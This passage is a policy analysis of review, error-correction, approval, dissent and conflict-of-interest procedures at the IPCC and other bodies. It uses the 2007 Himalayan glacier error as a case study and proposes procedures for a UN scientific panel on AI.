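Two to four **review editors** oversee each chapter. They can't be authors or reviewers of the material they oversee. They check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment, advise on disputed points and report in writing to governments. The authors remain responsible for the text, so review editors can press for changes but can't make them themselves.

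Replying to review comments takes a great deal of work. For Working Group I's part of the sixth assessment, 1,891 experts and 47 governments sent 78,007 comments to 234 authors, according to an IPCC infographic. That is 333 comments per author, or 320 without the final government round, for which the rules require no written replies. At ten minutes each, 320 replies would take an author about 53 hours. Difficult comments that authors had to discuss with colleagues presumably took longer.

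In the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), authors complained that outdated tools made it harder to handle review comments. They wanted an online system so that they would no longer have to merge spreadsheets or find that two people had answered the same comment.

### How the glacier error got through

In 2007, Working Group II wrote that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" was very high if warming continued at the current rate. Its next sentence contradicted this by projecting that the glaciers' area would likely shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year, which would leave a fifth of it. The glaciers actually covered about 33,000 square kilometres.

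Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035*, traced the figures to a 1996 paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, who predicted that the total area of glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. In April 1999 the Indian magazine *Down to Earth* printed the year as 2035 in an article about the Himalaya.

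The IPCC's two sentences match the magazine's wording almost exactly, and the IPCC's table of retreating glaciers has the same arithmetic error. One glacier retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, but both tables divide by 21, which gives 135 metres a year instead of 23.

The IPCC's authors cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, not the magazine or Kotlyakov. The WWF report has the correct rate for that glacier and does not contain the figure of 500,000. Banerjee and Collins suspect that one author pasted in the magazine's text as working notes, and that another later looked for a source and found the WWF report. They acknowledge that this is speculation.

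Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none of their comments was critical, according to the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010). Reviewers raised more objections to the second draft. The table below combines the council's account with that of Banerjee and Collins.

| Reviewer | Objection | Authors' reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Saltz, Ben-Gurion University | Glaciers that disappear can't still cover 100,000 km² | "Missed to clarify this one" | The contradiction stayed |
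| Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University | Some large glaciers in the western Himalaya may be growing | They could not get hold of the papers she suggested | No change |
| Another reviewer | A claim that these glaciers were receding fastest in the world relied on a table of Himalayan glaciers only | "Revised the section" | No change |
| Clair Hanson, technical support unit | The section had only one reference | "More references added" | Two more, including the WWF report |
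| Government of Japan | The stated probabilities were questionable | "Appropriate revisions and edits made" | The authors added "likely" to the second sentence and left the first alone |
| Government of India | A similar claim in the draft summary was "very drastic" and needed a reference | They had removed it and shortened the text | The claim left the summary but stayed in the chapter |

The Hindu concluded from India's comment that the government's reviewers had read the 20-page summary but not properly examined the chapter. The IPCC's authors had less excuse, because they knew where the summary's claim came from. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist and a lead author in Working Group I, says he also warned the IPCC in 2006, before publication.

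Harold Shapiro, who chaired the InterAcademy Council's review, suggested that the authors may have been "overwhelmed by the number of comments", though he said he was speculating (Science News, *Academies recommend that IPCC make changes*). This is plausible, but the number of comments doesn't fully explain the error. The chapter on Asia, which contained it, drew 1,553 comments over two rounds, somewhat fewer than the volume's average of about 1,850 per chapter. Only 16 comments on the second draft concerned the glacier section, and the authors replied to the objections.

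The larger problem was that nobody compared the replies with the text. Banerjee and Collins found eight replies in which the authors said only that they had made revisions. In five of those cases, the text had not changed. The InterAcademy Council identified two breakdowns in the review: the review editors' failure to catch this and the authors' failure to consider thoughtful comments carefully.

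The IPCC's forecast about Himalayan glaciers was in print for nearly three years. On 18 January 2010 the IPCC said it would look into the forecast (Hood 2010, *In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast*). By early February it had withdrawn the paragraph. According to Skeptical Science, a website about climate science, the InterAcademy Council later criticised the IPCC for taking more than a month to respond and for not explicitly admitting the error when it did.

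### What the InterAcademy Council recommended

In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the chair of the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. The council recommended that review editors use their full authority and write a summary of the most significant issues soon after reviewers' comments arrive. Authors would then answer those issues in detail, reply briefly to other substantive comments and ignore editorial ones.

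The council also pointed out that the review was not fully independent, because the co-chairs preparing a report helped choose its review editors. To fix this, someone outside the writing process would have to choose the editors and receive their reports. The council suggested a small group of experts or an international scientific body, though it was unsure which body could take on such a large task.

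The IPCC did not go that far. Under its 2013 procedures, each working group's bureau selects the review editors, normally including one of its own members. Authors still answer every comment on the first two drafts, and the total has risen from more than 90,000 comments in the fourth assessment to 206,478 in the sixth. Answering them all creates a complete record, which allowed outsiders to reconstruct the glacier mistake, but it also leaves authors less time for the comments that matter.

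### The IPCC's error protocol

The IPCC adopted a procedure for correcting published reports in May 2011 and amended it in 2013. The procedure covers errors of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided, and it cannot be used to reopen differences of opinion.

Anyone who finds an error reports it to the secretariat, which logs the claim and passes it to the current co-chairs of the relevant working group. The co-chairs and their bureau can dismiss a claim only if they all agree that it needs no action. Otherwise they consult the authors who led the chapter.

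If those authors agree that there is an error and it is only a misprint, the technical support unit fixes it. For anything more serious, the authors write a correction and the bureau approves it. If the authors disagree, a small review group examines the passage. If the group finds an error and still can't reach agreement with the authors, an independent committee of at least three experts takes over. In some cases the IPCC can end a dispute by publishing a "Contested Erratum", a notice that somebody has raised a problem the IPCC can't resolve before the next assessment.

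The protocol also requires the IPCC to coordinate corrections across chapters and summaries. That rule addresses part of what went wrong in 2007, when the authors removed a claim from the summary but left a stronger version in the chapter.

Resolving a disputed claim can take a long time, however. The IPCC has two months to appoint the review group, which then has two months to report. The independent committee can take another four months on the same schedule, so eight months can pass before anyone agrees the final wording. That may be tolerable for a report that governments will use for six years, but a brief on AI agents could be obsolete by then. The tracking system is also internal, and when the IPCC rejects a claim, it informs the person who made it but does not have to tell the public.

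### Outside review of the two AI reports

The International AI Safety Report's advisory panel should meet at least twice during work on each report and comment on drafts, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*. Civil society and industry leaders also reviewed the first full edition.

The UK government says that the chair and writers considered all the feedback and "included it where needed", but it does not say how long reviewers had to comment. It also calls industry's input valuable while denying that industry had any influence over the content. These statements can both be true if companies corrected factual errors and the writers resisted pressure to change the conclusions. Readers would need to see the reviewers' comments and the writers' replies to check this, and the project does not appear to publish either.

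The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI disclosed less outside review, apparently because less had taken place. In July it named its 40 members, its secretariat and its donors, but no outside reviewers. Its members described the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so that consultation was still to come.

The members could read one another's drafts, which was useful as internal review, but they were co-authors working to the same deadline. The word "preliminary" in the title was a fair warning, though officials who quoted the report's figures in Geneva five days later may not have repeated it.

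### A review that fits into six weeks

The IPCC has a faster procedure for its technical papers, which draw only on material already in its reports. Even these papers need two rounds of review of at least four weeks each, so review alone would take at least eight weeks, too long for a brief due in six.

The InterAcademy Council's own report is a better precedent. Its committee had about four months to complete the report. In August 2010, 12 named experts reviewed the draft, and two monitors appointed by the council's co-chairs checked that the committee considered every comment. The council kept the comments confidential, but an AI panel would not have to.

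A UN working group with six weeks could use this schedule:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Confirm eight outside reviewers and one review editor, and publish their names |
| 1–18 | Write the draft |
| 19–28 | Hold one outside review round; a staff member checks the headline numbers |
| 29–30 | The review editor lists the most important issues |
| 31–36 | The authors revise the text and answer the comments |
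| 37–38 | The review editor compares every reply with the revised text |
| 39–41 | The full panel decides whether to approve the brief |
| 42 | Publish the brief with the comments and replies, and open a correction log |

Ten days is enough for a review only if reviewers have kept the time free. The panel could ask about ten people in each of its seven subjects to be on call for a year, then choose eight when a brief begins. At least two of the eight should have published results that conflict with what the authors expect to find. If each reviewer makes 15 comments, the six authors will have 120 to answer. At ten minutes per comment, that takes 20 hours in total, or a little over three hours per author.

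Somebody other than the authors should choose the review editor, who should come from outside the panel. A science academy could supply a standing list of candidates. The review editor would publish a one-page statement with the brief, listing any serious objection that the authors had not resolved, but would not control the brief's wording. Comparing 120 replies with the text would take about six hours at three minutes each.

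Somebody who did not write the draft should trace each headline number to the study that first produced it, and check the place, period and unit as well as the figure. For 20 numbers at 20 minutes each, this takes less than seven hours. This check would very probably have caught the glacier error, since a checker who opened the WWF report would not have found the figure 500,000 in it. Tracing the claim only as far as the magazine article would not have caught the wrong year, because the article already contained it.

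If a headline finding fails review and the authors can't fix it by day 36, they should drop it or postpone the brief. They should agree on this rule at the start, because they will be reluctant to apply it on day 36.

**The correction log.** Each entry should give the date of the complaint, the passage, the decision and the reason, including when the panel rejects the complaint. Ten working days is a reasonable deadline for a decision. New evidence belongs in a separate list of updates, so that readers can distinguish a mistake from a finding that time has overtaken. The panel could start now with its July report:

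> "Over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new", on page 9 of the executive summary, is factually wrong. It should read "roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that had not existed in 1940". The economics chapter has the correct version.

Releasing preliminary drafts early, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed, would also save time and let anyone point out mistakes. The IPCC keeps its drafts confidential until it publishes the final report because they may not yet meet its standards. The same caution seems right for a brief on a security incident, because journalists will quote the draft and few will return for the final version.

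### What a short review loses

The most serious omission from a short review process is the second round of review. Without it, reviewers never find out whether the authors understood their comments, and only the review editor checks the text that the authors add in the last week. The IPCC has a milder form of this problem. Its citation of WWF, for example, first appeared in the final draft, after the experts had finished their review.

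Eight reviewers also know less than 1,891, and open registration allows somebody the authors have never heard of to point out a paper they have missed. A ten-day review period will exclude some good reviewers, especially those who teach full time or would have to read a long technical draft in their third language. The panel can partly make up for this by inviting comments after publication and treating them as seriously as comments on a draft.

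Governments lose their chance to comment before publication. This protects the text from political pressure, but it also removes reviewers who can catch mistakes. India was the only reviewer whose objection led the IPCC to remove a version of its mistaken claim about Himalayan glaciers from any part of its 2007 report.

The short form of review may be no worse than the full one for checking the numbers that officials will repeat. The error in the glacier paragraph remained after two full rounds and several correct objections. A longer third round would not have helped if the authors had answered it in the same way, but having one person check their replies against the text probably would have.

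### Signs of a weak review

Unanswered comments are the obvious sign of a weak review, and readers can find them quickly in a published log. Replies such as "revised" or "noted" also need checking, because the paragraph may not have changed. A reader with limited time could pick ten such replies and compare the draft with the final text.

A section that drew no critical comments may still be weak. The InterAcademy Council warned that even the IPCC's huge review leaves some subjects without critical comments. If nobody has challenged a headline finding, the review editor should ask one more specialist to read it.

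Reviewers from the authors' own circle are harder to spot from a list of names. People who have written papers together often share assumptions and may be reluctant to embarrass each other. For eight reviewers, a staff member could search for papers and employers shared with the authors in an hour or two and publish the results beside each name. One or two reviewers with such links are hard to avoid in a small field like AI safety testing, but six out of eight would be a bad sign. The InterAcademy Council suggested asking science academies and other scientific organisations to nominate reviewers, which would widen the choice.

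Finally, the claims in a summary may be stronger than those in the chapter it summarizes. The InterAcademy Council found many high-confidence statements with little evidence behind them in Working Group II's 2007 summary. It also cited a Dutch government agency's finding that the summary concentrated more on the harmful effects of climate change than the full report did. Governments had agreed to that emphasis, but an official who read only the summary would not have known about it. A reviewer can check for such differences by comparing the place, dates and degree of certainty in each sentence of the summary with those in the passage it comes from. The place and dates given with the UN panel's jobs figure do not match those in its source.

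## Recording disagreement and approving text without a full meeting

After the review, someone still has to release the text in the body's name, and waiting for a full meeting can take years. The IPCC's governments are supposed to review their own principles at least every five years. They began a review in 2020, but when the pandemic moved their meetings online, they postponed it until they could meet in person. It was still outstanding in March 2026, according to a secretariat paper for that month's session (IPCC, 2026). Procedural rules can still be used after a delay that long, but a brief on AI agents would be out of date.

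### The IPCC's three levels of endorsement

Governments at the IPCC don't examine every text equally closely. The IPCC defines three levels of endorsement, and the longest texts get the lightest.

| Level | What governments do | Texts that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Discuss and agree every line | Summaries for Policymakers |
| Adoption | Endorse the text section by section | The longer part of the Synthesis Report, and overview chapters of methodology reports |
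| Acceptance | Agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without going through it line by line | Full reports of the working groups, special reports and methodology reports |

An accepted working group report must state on its cover that governments have not approved it "in detail". The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters.

Each working group approves its own summary in a session that all governments can join, so the full IPCC can't change the summary afterwards. It can only note any substantial disagreements and accept the text.

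The Synthesis Report, which combines the working groups' findings, has a summary of 5 to 10 pages and a longer part of 30 to 50. The IPCC allows five to seven working days to go through both, or roughly 5 to 12 pages a day. At that pace, governments would need between one day and two and a half for a 12-page brief on AI. They receive the Synthesis Report drafts eight weeks before the session, so on the same schedule most of the delay would come before the session began.

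Some IPCC texts need none of the three levels of endorsement. Authors finalise a technical paper in consultation with the bureau, which acts as an editorial board. The IPCC also publishes workshop proceedings and guidance notes without endorsement, and the proceedings carry a notice that they have had no formal IPCC review.

Governments can delegate approval of technical papers fairly safely because the papers may use only material from existing IPCC reports. A brief on a new AI incident has no such reports to draw on, so whoever releases it is approving new findings.

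### What officers may decide between sessions

The IPCC's executive committee can deal with urgent matters and oversees the correction of errors, but it can't approve a report on the governments' behalf.

According to UNEP, IPBES divides the work between two bodies. The ten-member bureau handles requests about the programme and its products that can't wait for the next plenary, which usually meets once a year. It also monitors the secretariat and checks that people follow the rules. The 25-member Multidisciplinary Expert Panel manages peer review and advises on scientific questions. Together they can advance an assessment, but the plenary decides how IPBES adopts or approves its reports. According to IPBES, the plenary can also set up contact groups during a session, co-chaired by bureau members, to revise a summary and return it to the plenary.

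Delegation of this kind works only if everyone knows who holds which power. In February 2026 the IPCC's bureau listed several rules that had proved hard to interpret. One left unclear whether each working group's bureau selects its own authors or the whole bureau selects them together, even though the IPCC had existed for 37 years and had selected thousands of authors. The UN panel on AI could avoid this confusion with a one-page list of decisions and who may make each one.

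### Four ways to release a brief

The UN panel does not need governments to approve its text, so it only has to decide how many of its 40 members must agree. The times below are estimates.

| Who releases the text | Time needed | Whose authority it has | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The working group alone | Same day | The group's members | Workshop notes, data tables, drafts for comment |
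| The co-chairs | One or two days | Two elected officers | Corrections of fact |
| All members, in writing | About a week | The whole panel | Briefs with new findings |
| The group or co-chairs, provisionally, until the next full meeting | Same day, then a wait | Theirs at first, the panel's later | Urgent warnings |

Letting the group release its own text is quickest, and Morse and colleagues would have allowed it for preliminary drafts. But journalists will write "UN panel finds" whatever the cover says, and the other 34 members will have to defend a text they may not have read.

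Provisional release has a similar problem, since the panel may later have to withdraw a finding that officials have already used. The risk depends on how long the text stays provisional. In the spring the UN panel met online every week, so its members could have confirmed or corrected a text within days. The council of governments that Morse and colleagues proposed would have met three times a year, which could leave a text provisional for four months. The label on a provisional text should also state who has approved it so far. The panel labelled its September brief an "advance unedited version", which doesn't make clear who had approved it.

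**Written procedure.** A silence procedure, in which a text passes unless somebody objects by a deadline, is probably the best default for busy members. The EU allows its AI Act panel to use one.

One weakness of a strict no-objection rule is that a single objection blocks the text. Suppose each of 40 members has a 5% chance of objecting to a brief, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so most briefs would fail on the first attempt. If the text could pass with up to two objections, its chance of passing would rise to about 68%. Real objections are not independent, because members talk to one another and several will object to the same bad sentence, but the rule still gets harder to use as a group grows.

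The other weakness is that members who never opened the file count as agreeing, so a panel can approve a text unanimously even though only some of its members have read it.

The UN panel could deal with both problems by adopting a rule like this:

- The deadline is five working days, and members know the dates in advance.
- At least 27 of the 40 members, or two-thirds, must reply that they have read the text.
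- An objection must come with a reason and replacement wording.
- If one or two members still object after the authors have replied, the text passes and the panel publishes their objections as notes.
- If three or more object, the co-chairs call a meeting by video.

The six-week timetable in the previous section allows three days for the full panel's decision, but five working days would probably be better. When the IPCC's bureau discussed its rules in February, two members asked for more time even though they had just attended a meeting on the subject, and the secretariat took written comments a week later.

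### How the bodies handle dissent

The IPCC can formally reach consensus without unanimity. Governments must use their "best endeavours" to reach consensus, under the principle reproduced by EPA (2016), the American environmental agency. If they fail on a procedural matter, they follow the World Meteorological Organization's regulations. If they fail on a report, the differing views "shall be explained and, upon request, recorded".

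The IPCC requires authors to identify differing views that have significant scientific or technical support, and to give the arguments for them. Such a view therefore goes into a chapter even if no author or government holds it. For technical papers, the bureau can add a footnote if the text doesn't adequately reflect a view that governments raised in the final review.

The International AI Safety Report began with a rule on dissent, set out in the UK government's 2024 procedures. The chair tries to bring the advisory panel to consensus and makes the final decision if that fails. Panel members then see a near-final version and can have remaining disagreements noted in a footnote or an appendix.

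The interim edition of May 2024 has a page headed "Differing views", which includes two from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. The experts also wrote in the summary that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" (UK government). Objections can also be handled by changing the text, which is usually better for the person objecting than a note. Seoighe said in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* that Ireland had objected to earlier drafts over the treatment of fundamental human rights, and that the team had dealt with this in later versions.

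The procedures covered only the two versions of the first report, and the UK government planned to review them before any further versions. The table of contents of the second edition, published in February 2026, lists no section on differing views, though footnotes could still record some. Bengio and colleagues describe the advisory panel's contribution as "technical feedback only", as does *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the Key Update published in October 2025 between the two editions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). It is unclear whether advisers still have the right to a note.

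The two editions also express disagreement among researchers differently. The 2024 edition stated that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The 2026 edition called it plausible that progress would slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. A ministry can plan around three scenarios more easily, but it can't tell from the 2026 wording whether experts disagree with each other or are individually uncertain, which matters if it is choosing one of them as an adviser.

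A country's absence is harder to interpret than a footnote recording its disagreement. The United States had a nominee on the 2024 advisory panel but is not among the countries named in the 2026 edition, which gives no reason.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its July report as a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Its members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". The disclaimer is honest, and 40 people could hardly have finished in three months without something like it. But because it applies equally to every sentence, readers cannot tell a finding that all 40 members support from one that 21 support, and any member under pressure at home can disown any line of the report.

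The panel describes its job as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus. It reports some disagreements among researchers, such as the wide spread of economic forecasts, but doesn't appear to mark any finding that its own members dispute.

Morse and colleagues proposed that any member of a 40-government council could add a dissenting footnote, much as a state can attach a reservation to a treaty. Councils representing industry and civil society could also add footnotes if their members agreed unanimously. Changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 governments. These rules protect the text quite well against a single unhappy government. However, approving the whole report would also require two-thirds, so 14 governments acting together could apparently hold it up.

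For workshops, a simpler way of recording disagreement may be enough. The UK AI Security Institute's account of a meeting of an international AI network in San Diego lists points of consensus beside open questions. For example, participants agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but left open how to do it. Such a list can show a working group where to start next time without naming dissenters.

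### What consensus does to a text

A single agreed text is useful mainly because people stop arguing about it. Once governments have approved an IPCC summary, they are generally expected not to question it in other negotiations, especially those under the UN climate convention, according to *Governmental approval*, a chapter in De Pryck and Hulme's book on the IPCC. A minister can then cite the summary without first defending it.

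Experts disagree about whether governments change the IPCC's summaries for political reasons. John Houghton, a member of the IPCC's bureau, wrote in 2007 that governments had made no changes "for political or ideological reasons". The chapter describes how social scientists have increasingly challenged that claim and treat approval as a partly political process. They are very likely right, since diplomats from 195 governments negotiate the wording, but this doesn't show how much the wording changes or in which direction.

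Approval by consensus can leave a summary overconfident as well as too cautious. People have good reason to expect caution, because a minority that cannot publish a dissent can only bargain for weaker wording, and the majority will often accept it in order to finish. But the IPCC's 2007 summary on climate impacts doesn't fit this pattern well. India's objection removed the glacier claim, yet governments still approved the poorly supported statements of high confidence that the InterAcademy Council later criticised.

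The IPCC's own records allow a better test. The IPCC publishes the drafts that went to formal review, and lead authors must list in writing any changes they make to an accepted chapter to match the approved summary. Researchers could compare each summary before and after the approval session, and ask readers who don't know which version is which to mark every changed sentence as stronger, weaker or just clearer. The list of chapter changes would show how often the negotiated summary led authors to change the chapters it summarises. The test would still miss any wording that authors softened beforehand to avoid an objection they expected.

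If a group publishes dissent, the minority can state its view separately, so the majority can word its findings more firmly. Officials can also see which findings may not last. But a company that opposes a regulation can quote the three experts who disagreed and leave out the other 37. Even a fair reader who sees two views given equal space may conclude that the evidence is evenly balanced.

These risks seem manageable for dissent by experts. The panel can keep each note short and require dissenters to give their names, their reasons and the studies they rely on, which will usually discourage members who have no argument.

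Footnotes from governments are harder to justify. Readers mostly learn about a government's policy from its objection, and governments can already state their policies in the General Assembly and at the Global Dialogue. Putting the objection beside a scientific finding makes it look like evidence.

### Worked example: a seven-to-three split on entry-level hiring

Suppose ten members of a working group have to decide whether AI has reduced entry-level hiring. They have the American research that found relative falls in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and the Danish research that found effects close to zero. Seven members think AI has reduced hiring, and three do not.

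A seven-to-three vote is weak evidence because nobody chose the ten members as a sample of researchers. The UN panel also appears to have only one economist. If the economist is one of the three, reporting the count will mislead readers about which side has the relevant expertise. The group should first find out what the three dispute, because that determines how to write the finding.

**A majority finding with a note.** This is right when the evidence leans one way and the minority has a specific objection to it.

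> AI has reduced the hiring of workers under 25 in the most exposed occupations in the United States (*medium confidence*). Three of the ten members who assessed the evidence disagree. They think the studies do not adequately separate the effect of AI from that of higher interest rates.

Readers get a usable answer and learn what could overturn it. A one-sentence note would give the three dissenters' objection too much weight if they simply disliked the conclusion, and too little if they had a body of good studies on their side.

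Presenting two positions, each with its evidence, is right when members' disagreement reflects one in the research and each side can cite credible studies.

> Employment of young workers in American occupations exposed to AI has fallen relative to that of other workers. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think employers are using AI for tasks they used to give to new recruits. Others think most of the fall has different causes, which would fit Danish research that found almost no effect on hiring. Studies that follow similar firms in both countries before and after they adopt AI would help settle the question.

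This version leaves out the vote because the number of members on each side adds no evidence beyond the studies. It is a poor choice when only one side has evidence, because it makes the two sides look equal. Before using it, the seven members in the majority should write out the minority's case, and the three in the minority should confirm that it represents their view.

A single finding with lower confidence is appropriate when all ten experts agree on the direction of the effect and differ only on how much to trust the evidence.

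> AI may have reduced the hiring of workers under 25 in some exposed occupations (*low confidence*). Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and research in Denmark found effects close to zero.

The wording with "may" is the easiest to agree on, so tired groups will be tempted by it. If the three think that AI has had no effect, "may" hides the dispute, and an official will think all ten people are unsure when most have made up their minds.

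The second version seems best on the evidence in the UN panel's July report, because the American and Danish results support different conclusions. Another advantage, which the vote obscured, is that all ten members could probably sign its first sentence, because they agree that the fall happened and disagree only about its cause.

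## Declaring and managing conflicts of interest

Suppose one of the three dissenters in the hiring example works for a company that sells AI to employers. The dissenter's argument about interest rates may still be right, but the company would benefit if governments believed it. The group has to decide whether this member should help write the finding and what to tell readers about the member's job.

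### Conflicts, biases and known views

The IPCC (2011) defines a **conflict of interest** as a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity in their work for the IPCC, or create an unfair advantage for any person or organisation. Governments approved the IPCC's conflict of interest policy in November 2011 and last amended it in August 2024.

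The IPCC expects its authors to have biases, meaning strongly held points of view, and manages these biases by putting people who disagree on the same team. Someone who believes a view is correct and does not stand to gain from it personally has no conflict of interest.

Two researchers might both have argued for years that AI agents could escape human control, while one of them also owns a company that sells software for containing agents. The owner may have to leave the room when the group discusses such software. For the other researcher, it is enough that the group includes someone who disagrees.

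Tucker and colleagues write that the July report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some of the UN panel's most prominent members. They object that the panel never explained how it selected and ranked its topics, but they do not doubt those members' integrity. In the IPCC's terms, their complaint is about bias, so recusal would be the wrong remedy. They ask for a published account of the ranking, which would help.

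The IPCC's policy is less clear about people who might be influenced without profiting. It also describes a conflict as a case where an individual "could secure a direct and material gain", which is narrower than impaired objectivity. A professor whose laboratory depends on a company's grant gains nothing directly by writing favourably about that company, but may find it hard to criticise. UNEP's *Proposal for a conflict-of-interest policy for the science-policy panel* (2023), a draft for the new panel on chemicals and waste, copies most of the IPCC's text but extends the test to gains by an organisation. An AI panel should adopt this extension because it clearly covers an employee who owns no shares.

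Experts have to declare only current interests, which include a pending job application but not the possibility of applying one day. A former employee of an AI company who kept their shares must therefore declare them, while a member who hopes to join the same company after their term has nothing to declare. It would be unreasonable to ask experts to declare such hopes, but the UN panel could ask members to report job talks with AI developers when the talks begin.

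### From the form to the decision

The IPCC states in its conflict of interest policy that the requirements do not assess anyone's character or ability to stay objective, and it tells people on the declaration form that answering "yes" to a question may have no effect on their role. This seems wise, since people who feel accused will probably disclose less.

The procedure for an author runs as follows:

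1. **Declaration.** Before appointment, the candidate fills in a form about jobs, consulting, research money, investments, patents, expert testimony and unpaid posts such as board seats. It also asks who pays for the candidate's travel, and whether the IPCC's work could harm the interests of close relatives, colleagues or the candidate's own department. Candidates may leave out broadly diversified funds that they do not control, since otherwise most people with a pension would have to declare one.
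2. **Review.** The bureau of the relevant working group checks the form before the author starts work. It can refer a difficult case to a conflict-of-interest committee, which consists of the elected members of the IPCC's executive committee and two legal experts from UN bodies.
3. **Resolution.** If there is a conflict, the reviewers discuss with the author how to end it. The author might sell an investment, or accept **recusal**, which means stepping out of the discussions or decisions that the conflict affects.
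4. **Appeal.** An author who disagrees can ask the committee to look again, but must follow the bureau's decision in the meantime. Reviewers may not take part in their own cases.
5. **Renewal.** Authors report changes every year, and the form also asks them to report any change promptly.

Most declarations presumably lead to no action. An author with a conflict that nobody can resolve has to leave unless the committee makes an exception. It can do so only if the author's contribution is unique and the IPCC can keep the conflict from harming the report. The committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for letting the author stay.

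Everything else stays confidential, and the secretariat destroys the forms five years after the assessment cycle ends. Readers therefore learn about the rare author who stayed despite a conflict, but not about an author who stepped out of a discussion. Such a recusal may explain why a chapter contains little about a particular product.

The policy covers officers, lead authors, review editors and the professional staff of the technical support units, but not contributing authors or expert reviewers. If the UN panel brings in outside specialists, its own rules should cover both groups, because a labour economist who writes two pages of a brief might also consult for an AI company.

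Renewing declarations once a year is too slow for briefs that take six weeks. Members of the UN panel could confirm or amend their declarations at the start of each brief, once they know its subject. At five minutes per member, this would take the panel less than three and a half hours in total.

### How other bodies handle interests

| Body | What it does about experts' interests |
|---|---|
| IPCC | Reviews forms in confidence and publishes a conflict only when an author stays despite it |
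| Chemicals and waste panel (2023 draft) | Follows the IPCC closely, but sends every form to one committee |
| World Health Organization | Discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| European Medicines Agency | Puts individual members' forms in a searchable public database |
| International Agency for Research on Cancer | Lets "invited specialists" with conflicts inform a group, but not evaluate the evidence |
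| Ozone technology panel | Includes experts from industry as members |
| EU's AI Act panel | Requires independence from every AI provider |
| UN panel on AI | Requires disclosure, but does not appear to have published a procedure for what follows |

The descriptions of the health and medicines bodies come from Tucker and colleagues, who recommend that the UN panel publish an itemised declaration for each member.

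The cancer agency's arrangement looks the most useful for AI. A chemist at a company that makes a solvent may know better than anyone how workers handle it. The group can question the chemist and then judge without them whether the solvent causes cancer. However, people who spend several days together influence one another during breaks as well as in the meeting. A panel that works online can reduce this influence by asking its questions in writing.

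The EU is the strictest of these bodies. The European Commission says experts on the EU's AI Act panel must be independent of AI providers when they apply and "throughout the term of office". CADE's *EU seeks experts for new scientific panel to oversee AI Act implementation* reports that this rule excludes anyone who currently works or consults for a developer. Applicants also declare financial stakes, intellectual property and the affiliations of close relatives.

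The EU has good reason to be stricter than the UN about conflicts of interest. The EU's experts, unlike the UN panel, can issue alerts that lead to an investigation, so a member employed by a company's rival could do that company real damage.

The chemicals draft also differs from the IPCC's procedure in two useful ways. It would let anyone with a reasoned concern about a potential conflict write to the bureau. It would also cover research support from any source, where the IPCC's text mentions support from the private sector. For AI, a rule like this would cover support from charitable foundations, some of whose donors made their money in technology.

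### What the UN panel requires

A UN General Assembly resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated and, if appointed, "on an ongoing basis". The resolution does not specify who receives the updates, reviews them or decides how to respond.

Negotiators made the duty to disclose conflicts of interest firmer but arguably narrower. A draft by the United Nations (2025) encouraged disclosure of "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The next United Nations (2025) draft replaced "encourages" with "requires" but dropped those adjectives. Without them, a candidate who sincerely believes that a grant has no effect on their judgement can conclude that they have no conflict to disclose. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* describes a broader duty, covering all interests that "could create"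 a conflict. This rule is better because someone other than the candidate decides whether a conflict exists.

Members are also UN "experts on mission", a status with its own rules on conduct and accountability. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. This promise doesn't help much when a member owns shares in a company, because shareholders have a financial reason to want their company to do well even without instructions.

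Tucker and colleagues point out that the July report contains no declarations of individual members' interests. Members may well have filed declarations with the UN, as the resolution requires, but outsiders can't check what they declared or whether anyone read it.

The Assembly appoints the panel's members and has not provided a way to remove them, so recusal is probably the strongest measure the panel can apply on its own.

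Ukraine's objection to the Russian nominee shows why a review procedure would help. Ukraine's delegate said the nominee's links to Russian institutions raised concerns about "a potential conflict of interest", according to the United Nations. The members page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, as a managing director at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national commission on AI ethics. In the IPCC's terms, a potential conflict is a reason to declare and review an interest, but not by itself a reason to exclude anyone. With no published review, the Assembly had only Ukraine's suspicion and the Secretary-General's recommendation to consider.

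The July report's references include papers or web pages about language models from 11 developers. Three of these developers have ties to members of the group. They are Sberbank, Meta, which employs one member, and Alibaba, whose cloud business another member founded. The citations look routine, and there is no sign that these members chose them, but a short note that members do not select or grade evidence from their own employers would settle the matter.

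### Members with company ties

By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main posts at large American technology companies. The panel's biographies list members at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce.

Counting only large American companies omits at least four more members whose biographies list current company roles: Neznamov at Sberbank, the chief scientist of Multiverse Computing, a founding partner of the AI services firm Ghamut and the chief executive of CoastGIS. Three others co-founded companies, including Ressa, whose news site Rappler is in an industry that AI is changing. The biographies do not show whether those three still own shares.

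The limit of two members per affiliation prevents any one company from dominating the panel, but the industry as a whole still could, because 20 companies could supply two members each.

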